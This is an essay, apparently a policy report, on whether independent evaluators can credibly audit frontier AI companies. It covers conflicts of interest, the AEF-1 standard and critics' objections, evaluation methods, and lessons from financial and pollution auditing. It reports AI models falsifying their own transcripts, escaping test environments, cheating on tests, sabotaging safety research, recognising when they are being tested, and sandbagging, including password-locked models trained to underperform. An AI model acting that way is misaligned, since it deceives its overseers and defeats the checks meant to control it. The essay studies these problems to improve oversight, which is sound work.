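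Coefficient Giving handles similar conflicts among its grantmaking staff according to how serious they are. The employee might have to disclose the conflict to the people approving the grant, let an independent reviewer evaluate it, or withdraw completely. METR used disclosure and a reviewer. Withdrawal would have been a stronger safeguard, at least from the day the talks began, but METR had the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people on the study.

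Staff also move in the other direction. METR announced in its progress report that it had hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI, and he later worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. In September 2026, Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. A former employee might feel loyal to the company or might have left because of a grievance. Either way, they know where the company's problems are, which is very useful to an evaluator.

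Personal ties are the hardest to manage, because recusal doesn't remove a tie such as a marriage. The Hugging Face investigators published their findings in August, and news of Christiano's appointment came in September. Those dates support METR's account, but they don't show when Christiano and OpenAI first discussed the position. The investigation doesn't read like a favor to OpenAI, since it revealed that agents had falsified their own transcripts.

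Holden Karnofsky has had ties to an evaluator, a funder, and an AI company. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from when he was its unpaid advisor, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He had also co-founded Open Philanthropy, which, according to Gyges, funded the organization METR emerged from. Gyges adds that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

The best evidence of actual influence on evaluators concerns access, which gives companies power over them even without pressure from donors. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected some judgment calls in the *Frontier Risk Report*. In the November study, METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR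 could tell the public about the cancellation but couldn't carry out the check.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, on December 4, 2025. It sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist. Evaluators who must meet the standard also helped write it. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's staff contributed to AEF-1.

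The AEF-1 standard covers independence, access and transparency. Its basic condition for independence is that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." A testing firm that OpenAI owned could not meet the standard when it evaluated OpenAI.

For most other ties, AEF-1 requires only disclosure. An evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and specifically whether any evaluation staff also work for the company or its direct competitors. It must also disclose any stake a competitor holds in it, but the stake alone doesn't disqualify it. Goodfire could therefore meet this part of AEF-1 by stating that Anthropic owns some of its shares, if it still does.

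An evaluator completes the checklist for a particular piece of work and publishes the answers, as METR did for the *Frontier Risk Report* and for its study at Anthropic. Because every evaluator answers the same questions, readers can compare arrangements and easily notice a missing answer. It is harder to notice that the checklist lacks a relevant question. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment at Anthropic, although a member of its team had been discussing a job there. Readers learned about the talks because METR disclosed them separately.

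### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his first post on the subject, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), Bak-Coleman objected more to the field's structure than to any one person's conduct. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He found the same names at several of the Forum's 12 members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was previously its chief operating officer, and was a founding advisor at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organization Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors.

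He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funding an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures." Few people would trust the evaluator just because a charity stood between it and the oil companies. He also applied METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the full details, and he evidently thinks many would.

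The comparison is fair as a test of appearances, and Bak-Coleman says public trust is part of his point, but it's less convincing as evidence of bias. He links to a review of drug and device studies by Cochrane, a medical research network, which found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favorable conclusions more often than others did. The review compared large numbers of studies with different sponsors. Nobody can do that yet for frontier AI, because so few organizations have had inside access to the companies, and many of those organizations share donors. The Cochrane review also concerns manufacturers that paid for the research, whereas an AI company's investor who gives to a charity that funds an evaluator is a couple of steps further away.

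Some people involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and, on December 3, published a second post arguing that it was full of loopholes. In his invented example, a company's co-founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization with money from the charity of their father, who invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably would, but only if the evaluator decides they are relevant.

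His comparison with medicine is more practical. The conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes up about a page and AEF-1 about 19, yet journal policies cover some interests that AEF-1 leaves out. Under the policy of the journal *PNAS*, a competing interest is relevant if it arose in the 48 months before submission, whereas AEF-1 covers only jobs that staff hold at the time. Under a 48-month rule, METR would have had to list Cunningham's work at OpenAI, and Transluce would have had to list Luke Hewitt's. Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card before he coauthored a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o.

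Bak-Coleman also wants stricter treatment of competitors. AEF-1 prohibits control by the company under evaluation, but it doesn't expressly prohibit control by a rival. Under its terms, OpenAI could control the organization that evaluates Anthropic, and vice versa. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology consider a panelist's tie to a company relevant if the company makes a competing product. The panelist may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

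These are good criticisms, and most are easy to address. In a few lines, the Forum could extend the employment question to the past four years, add pending job offers and ban control by a competitor. Like medical journals' rules, these changes would mostly require more disclosure. Cunningham and Hewitt's earlier work for OpenAI was already public, but with these changes readers would have found it in the report instead of having to search for it.

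Bak-Coleman's objections about donors and future access are harder to address. He argues that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If he's right, pointing him to AEF-1 did not answer the main argument of his first post. The Forum could require evaluators to list their large donors' known investments, although a small nonprofit might struggle to trace money from a pooled fund. No checklist can stop evaluators from wanting companies to give them access again.

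### Gyges's case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges answers no. He begins with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges doubts that METR's staff could meet the same standard, and he suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

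That is a sensible suggestion, and METR can now afford it. But Gyges goes beyond his evidence on the RAND grant. He suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits he can't prove it. Even if he's right, that would show only that Coefficient wanted to support METR, not that anyone wanted a lenient report on Anthropic.

He also calls METR complicit for not correcting Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. METR had disclaimed this kind of role in 2024, but repeating the disclaimer in September 2026, when many more people were listening, would still have helped.

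Gyges's argument about staffing doesn't depend on anyone's motives. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges joked that he wasn't sure METR had enough relevant staff to start a poker game. That is an exaggeration, since METR lists more than 25 technical staff, but the problem is serious because a small team depends heavily on what the company chooses to show it first. Money can help METR hire more people. Barnes said that METR competes for researchers with companies whose pay was "skyrocketing," and that fundraising limited its hiring.

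His strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, which would still apply if METR's staff had no personal ties to the company. A completely independent evaluator would be trustworthy, but without the power to demand documents, it might have very little to report.

### The attack on effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival, and its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. In September 2026 this history became a political problem for the evaluators. Curi reported that critics had singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to the movement, and that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies.

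Kevin Bass (2026) made a much broader accusation on X on September 14, writing that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and calling for a congressional investigation. He claimed that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argued that METR can't let Anthropic fail because the foundation funds much of the field. He added that the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, which creates demand for evaluators.

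METR refuses money from Anthropic and its employees, so it is not on the company's payroll. Concern about donors with a financial stake in Anthropic is still reasonable. Bak-Coleman anticipated a possible defense, that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

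For that to influence a report, however, METR's staff would have to expect harsh findings to noticeably reduce Anthropic's value, the foundation's budget to shrink as a result, and METR to then receive less. The $10 million Gyges traced is about a seventh of what METR raised in six months, so METR could probably survive without it. It would also be odd for a foundation that gives money to reduce the risks of AI to pressure METR to play those risks down.

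Bass's theory is also very hard to disprove. According to the theory, METR is protecting Anthropic's share price if it reports that a model is safe, and spreading the alarm that keeps its donors interested if it reports that a model is dangerous. Because the theory fits both results, it can't be used to judge whether a particular result is wrong.

Evaluators' shared beliefs may affect their independence more than their shared funding does. People who joined the field because they fear losing control of AI will probably look hardest for signs of that, and might read an ambiguous transcript as more sinister than other researchers would. This would bias them against the companies, while friendships and hopes of access would bias them in the companies' favor, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Beliefs also affect which subjects evaluators choose, so a field funded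 mostly by one kind of donor could examine rogue agents thoroughly and neglect more ordinary harms.

### Could anyone more independent do the work?

AI companies and safety officials responded to critics by saying that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluate their models. This defense holds for past employment, because an evaluator that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a frontier AI company, or who knew people there, would lose many of the researchers who understand how companies train and monitor their models.

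METR needs people with Cunningham's experience, but that doesn't justify all of its ties to the companies it assesses. It doesn't need to share a building with their employees, and it could forbid its staff to discuss jobs with a company while they are evaluating it.

The proposed alternatives also have problems. Curi mentions consultants such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's idea that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Consultants want repeat business, and competitors have an interest in finding fault. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This could make evaluators less dependent on any one company or donor for income, but they would still hire from the same small community.

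Evaluators also argue that disclosure lets readers judge the conflicts. METR promises to reduce its conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest. Disclosure works best when readers can also check the analysis, as they can with most of Palisade's experiments on public models. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November study know about the job offer and can trust the result less, but they can't work out how much less they should trust it.

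METR's published record is some evidence against a simple bias toward Anthropic. METR published a critical review of one of the company's risk reports in May 2026, and Jurkovic and colleagues published another in October, when Anthropic could still have vetoed it. An evaluator that wanted above all to please the company would hardly have published either. In October, METR criticized the reasoning but still agreed that the risk was low, which was the conclusion Anthropic cared about most. That agreement would suggest bias only if the risk was higher, or if people without METR's ties would have judged the same evidence differently.

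In its letter, the Forum asks each company to admit several evaluation organizations and let them report where their conclusions differ. If two teams with different donors and friends reached the same conclusion from the same private evidence, their funding and personal ties would matter much less. OpenAI has admitted four organizations but gave each a different question.

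## Are the methods good enough to support an auditor's verdict?

Two evaluators with different donors and friends could study the same private evidence and reach the same wrong conclusion if their tests can't detect the danger they are looking for. An audit opinion needs a claim that can be checked and a method that would show if it were false. For example, an auditor can check a company's stated bank balance by asking the bank. The claim that a company is unlikely to lose control of its models is much harder to check.

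More access doesn't solve this by itself, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. These questions have fairly good answers when METR's time horizon is used to support a claim about software tasks, but all three are hard to answer when the claim is that a company has its models under control.

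### Is there a claim to check?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks outside groups should aim to verify slowdowns and audit safety policies, but that current talk of doing so is "putting the cart before the horse." Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) calls the science of loss of control nascent at best. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. It's hard to limit the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, similarly told TIME in 2024 that plans to test models for danger might depend on tests that did not yet exist.

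Cotra also thinks the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. One example is Anthropic's claim that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without the company noticing. An evaluator who found severe misalignment would refute this, but one who found nothing would learn little, because the claim concerns faults that are hard to notice. "Loss of control" is also a broad term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A company that calls the risk low should therefore say whether it means an incident that harms a few people and ends the same day or one that nobody can ever reverse.

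Some newer claims are more precise. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo examine, among other things, whether strong tests can get its models to try to subvert their controls. Apollo could disprove the claim that they can't by producing one clear attempt. But a company could be right about each of its narrow claims and still lose control of its models in a way that none of them covers.

For now, Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence than verify existing claims. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as possible. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 that outside scrutinizers were more like scientists than auditors.

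Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they can't easily share in private because they are competitors. Their researchers already read rivals' system cards, but the cards rarely contain enough practical detail to copy a method. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

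Holz, in the 2026 *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, is also concerned about secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but says nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. In the DseWiki case, outsiders did discover such an incident, but they couldn't reproduce it.

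Cotra acknowledges that publication has limits, including trade secrets and the time it takes. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That seems optimistic, since OpenAI held back most of the raw reasoning the investigators had quoted, and the investigators did not release the prompts they gave their AI analysts. METR's November study of Anthropic was much further from her ideal because most of its best evidence was redacted.

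### Models that recognize a test

Even a precise claim is hard to check if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real work or conversation, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

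The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, so the problem seems to be getting worse as models improve.

These scores measure what a model can recognize when asked, and a model might never consider the question on its own. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. A model could deliberately score badly to hide its awareness.

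Evaluators can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the public-weight models it examined distinguish tests from ordinary use in their internal processing. Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.6's awareness by steering, or altering the model's internal signals as it runs. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model then mentioned tests less often, but that its unspoken awareness changed little.

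The 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. A clean result may therefore show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

Making tests more realistic is a partial remedy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could pick out the test from a pair of transcripts only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

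The models were better at recognizing tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself was suspicious. Without extended reasoning, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of the scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 17.1% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues thought some of this might be unavoidable, since models probably weren't yet doing such high-stakes work. That is changing as Claude takes over more of Anthropic's internal research, so a research task is now weaker evidence of a test. Evaluators inside a company could also build tests from transcripts of real work.

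Sometimes the right conclusion may be that a test can't support a verdict. According to a forum comment collected in Ivanov, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave evaluation awareness as one reason it couldn't properly test Claude Opus 4.6. Similarly, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion, which tells investors that the auditor has reached no conclusion about the accounts.

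METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a related problem. A later model might appear to misbehave less because it behaves better or because it hides its misbehavior better, so a better test result could be a bad sign. An auditor needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right before basing a verdict on the test.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

METR's October verdict that the risk at Anthropic had been low depended mainly on the models' limited abilities. The reliability of such a verdict depends on how accurately the tests measure those abilities, and a model can fail a test that it is able to pass.

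The most worrying reason is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its true level. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest to test whether evaluators could catch it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. The team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

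The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 they would average by tossing a coin for each model.

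Training did help in another way, by restoring a sandbagging model's full performance after a single correct example of a test question. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to know why it did badly before, as long as the training brings out its full ability. The result is encouraging for that purpose, provided the company lets evaluators train the model and they have a correct answer to train it on.

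The contest doesn't show how often real evaluators would miss sandbagging. It had one team of investigators and only ten models, including those in a practice round. Passwords may also be easier to overcome than a model's own reasons for underperforming. But people had trained these models to underperform, which may make them harder to catch than a model that reasons openly about its strategy.

Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common cause of low scores today. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier METR work in which, on certain agent tasks, the way evaluators set up a model affected scores much more than which version they tested. A model may also fail because it refuses the task or a website blocks it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a person can fix such problems in a handful of trials but not across hundreds of tasks. Scores also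 depend on computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for models given larger budgets and repeated attempts, but describes them as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might improve performance.

Evaluators often lack the time to try such methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that short deadlines and limited access and information can make evaluations less rigorous. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, which limits how many questions they can ask.

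Tests can also be too easy. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

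A good score usually shows that a model can do something, unless it cheated or had seen the answers, but a bad score is weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, though, only a very large measurement error could hide a dangerous capability. Company staff also use these models for months and have strong reasons to get the best performance from them, so they would probably notice if an evaluator had badly underestimated one.

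### From a clean sample to a rare catastrophe

Suppose an evaluator solves both of these problems. The model can't recognize the test, and the evaluator has drawn out everything it can do. The evaluator then gives the model 1,000 independent chances to sabotage its work, and it never does. If p is the true chance of sabotage on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

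p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A model that sabotaged its work in about 0.3% of trials would still pass a 1,000-trial test about one time in 20.

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

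A thousand trials without a failure can't show that the true failure rate is far below 0.3%, though it could be, or could even be zero. A 0.3% rate would be excellent for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but alarming for sabotage at a company whose agents perform a million tasks a week.

The calculation also generously assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator notices all sabotage. If the 1,000 trials are really 20 scenarios, each reworded 50 times, and the model reacts the same way to every version of a scenario, there are only 20 independent trials and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%. If the evaluator notices only half of all sabotage, the limit for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%.

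Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in the four models they tested. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. Without a real case of sabotage, the researchers found it hard to tune the grader. They also warned that a model prone to sabotage might act only when it was very confident of not being caught, or might wait for some other trigger. If the trigger never appears in the test, even three million clean trials would not show how the model behaves when it does.

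A single failure is rarely a catastrophe, since monitoring might catch it or the damage might be small. Auditors could therefore combine a modest limit on the failure rate with evidence about the safeguards. But they can't multiply the probability that an agent fails by the probability that the safeguards fail, because the same circumstance might cause both failures. Agents can also influence one another, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, where they shared their discoveries. Treating each of those agents as an independent trial would badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

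### What an auditor could verify now

Information security has firmer standards. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing it, has supported independent certification for about two decades. If a company claims that only 40 named employees can download a model's weights and that it records every download, an auditor can inspect the permissions, try to download the weights from an unauthorized account and check whether the records show the attempt. These steps have a good chance of revealing a false claim. A certificate means that someone has checked specific protections, but it doesn't prove that a determined government couldn't steal the weights.

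An auditor can also check whether a company followed its own written procedure. If a policy requires certain tests and an executive's signature before a release, the auditor can look for the results and the signature and check that both came before the release. The policy's wording may be ambiguous, as OpenAI conceded in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but a company can clarify it much more easily than anyone can learn to measure a model's intentions.

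Auditors can check some safeguards against loss of control in the same way. For example, they can establish as a fact whether monitoring covers every training run. OpenAI's did not when Rein and Kaufman began their work there. Attacks by skilled red-teamers provide useful evidence of whether monitoring would catch a capable model that was trying hard to avoid it, but auditors would still have to use their judgment.

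A company can comply with its safety policy without its model being safe. It could run every required test as written, yet the results could mislead because the model detected each time that it was being tested. An auditor could then honestly report full compliance, and many readers would conclude that the model was safe. Audit reports should therefore give separate conclusions on security, compliance and loss of control, with a level of confidence for each. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are one way to express that confidence.

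*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects to the whole arrangement because it lets companies continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous. The essay would put the burden of proof on the companies, and it cites the UK AI Security Institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety." Who bears the burden is very important because current methods are weak. Companies probably couldn't release their most capable models if they had to prove that loss of control was extremely unlikely, but they can release almost anything if the public has to prove danger. Auditors can report that the evidence is inconclusive, but lawmakers have to decide what a company may do in the meantime.

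### Would the methods improve with practice?

Supporters of early audits reply that no field started with good methods. Financial auditors once commonly accepted a company's word about the goods in its warehouses. In 1938 investigators discovered that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented much of its inventory, although its auditors had approved the accounts. Auditors had been giving opinions for decades by then. In response to this failure, the profession began to require them to observe the stock count and confirm with customers what they owed the company.

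Anthropic has proposed practice runs before formal testing, to make sure that the tests work and that a third party can validate them. It compares the eventual system with safety testing for food, medicine, cars and aircraft. METR also supports trying external evaluations first, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), independent verification will become a field of its own and give insurers a trusted basis for judging catastrophic risks.

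Evaluators have already solved some problems in practice. An evaluator who tests a model through an API normally has to show the company its questions, and the company could train later models on them. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google couldn't see, and without seeing the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the method relied on partly redacted code and on hardware that could confirm which program was running. The evaluators still had to trust Google for some steps, and the pilot left some things unverified, which a later pilot can work on.

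The comparison with accounting is weaker for loss of control itself. Investigators could count the goods at McKesson & Robbins and find that the auditors had been wrong. If an auditor wrongly approves a model that hides its intentions, the mistake may go unnoticed until the model causes serious harm. Smaller incidents provide some of the missing feedback. Evaluators learned from the Hugging Face attack that agents may falsify their own transcripts, so anyone who audits those transcripts now has to check for this. But evaluators can learn this way only if companies disclose their incidents and the early ones are small enough to recover from.

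## What does a formal audit regime provide that voluntary testing lacks?

In a formal audit regime, the law requires companies to give auditors access to their records, or at least penalizes refusal. Better methods alone would not secure that access. The law also settles who appoints and pays the auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what standard applies, who receives the results, who is liable for a bad audit, and who supervises the auditors. Proposals for AI audits borrow heavily from the auditing of American public companies, which Congress regulated more strictly through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

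### Auditing under Sarbanes-Oxley

A publicly traded company has to file audited accounts every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Auditors can't search the company's offices, but they can refuse to give an opinion if the company withholds evidence, and the SEC generally doesn't accept accounts without an auditor's opinion. Sarbanes-Oxley also prohibits executives from coercing or misleading an auditor. By contrast, Anthropic faced no legal consequence when it canceled METR's planned check of its computing.

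Public companies pay for their own audits. To stop executives from choosing a friendly auditor, the law gives a committee of independent directors the power to hire the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. Audit firms can't sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to companies they audit, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for the firm in the past year.

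Auditors of different companies apply the same rules, so investors can compare their opinions. Those opinions appear in the companies' annual reports even when they are unfavorable. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers fail to correct must report it to the board, and if the board doesn't promptly inform the SEC, the auditor must do so.

Investors can sue an auditor who approved misleading accounts for a share offering, and the SEC can bar accountants from auditing public companies. Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a private nonprofit corporation that decides who can perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. The PCAOB also inspects samples of auditors' past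 work, and nobody has a comparable power to inspect the past work of METR or Apollo.

### Where financial auditing has failed

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after conceding that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly failed for years to confirm some of the largest balances with the bank.

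These cases do not directly test the current American rules, since Enron collapsed before Sarbanes-Oxley and Wirecard was mainly subject to German law. But the American system has had its own failures. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. They then improved the files for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019. Staff moved between the PCAOB and the firms it supervised, much as they do between METR and AI companies.

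In 2023, KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion two weeks before the bank failed. A clean opinion mainly means the accounts are fairly stated, although auditors should also flag serious doubt that a company will survive the next year. Brundage and colleagues describe a lasting "expectations gap" between what auditors promise and what the public thinks an audit guarantees. They also warn that auditors can focus on procedure and miss larger problems. Both dangers would probably be worse in AI, where few readers can judge what an auditor examined.

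Sarbanes-Oxley also left companies paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, the researchers knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested such a reform.

### The experiment in Gujarat

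Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

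Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of the work and was nearly double what plants under the old system reported paying. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

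Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new system's incentives.

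Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences among plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more truthful audits might not have reduced pollution.

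The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

A government could easily copy the central payment for AI audits. MINT Research reports that AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select." Random assignment would be harder because it needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a handful of organizations have examined a frontier AI company from the inside. Back-checks would work for facts that a second team can verify, such as who can download a model's weights.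 They would work less well for a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, since two teams could honestly disagree.

### How much confidence an audit can justify

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell a quick review from a deep investigation. Auditors mostly look for mistakes and carelessness at the lower two levels, and also try to rule out deliberate deception by the company at the upper two.

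| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Glaring problems; the auditor takes much on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence and selective reporting of results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
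| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources | Several million dollars a year |

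Suppose a company says it never releases a model without completing its safety tests. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the release policy, interview a few staff and run some tests on one model. At AAL-2, it would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check the decision records for that model's release. At AAL-3, it would watch release decisions as the company made them. At AAL-4, it would also look for evidence that the company had hidden a model or falsified its records.

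Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. From AAL-3 upward, they require that someone other than the company pay the auditor. They consider AAL-4 infeasible with current technology, but think it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments begin soon. AAL-4 could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would assume that the other might cheat.

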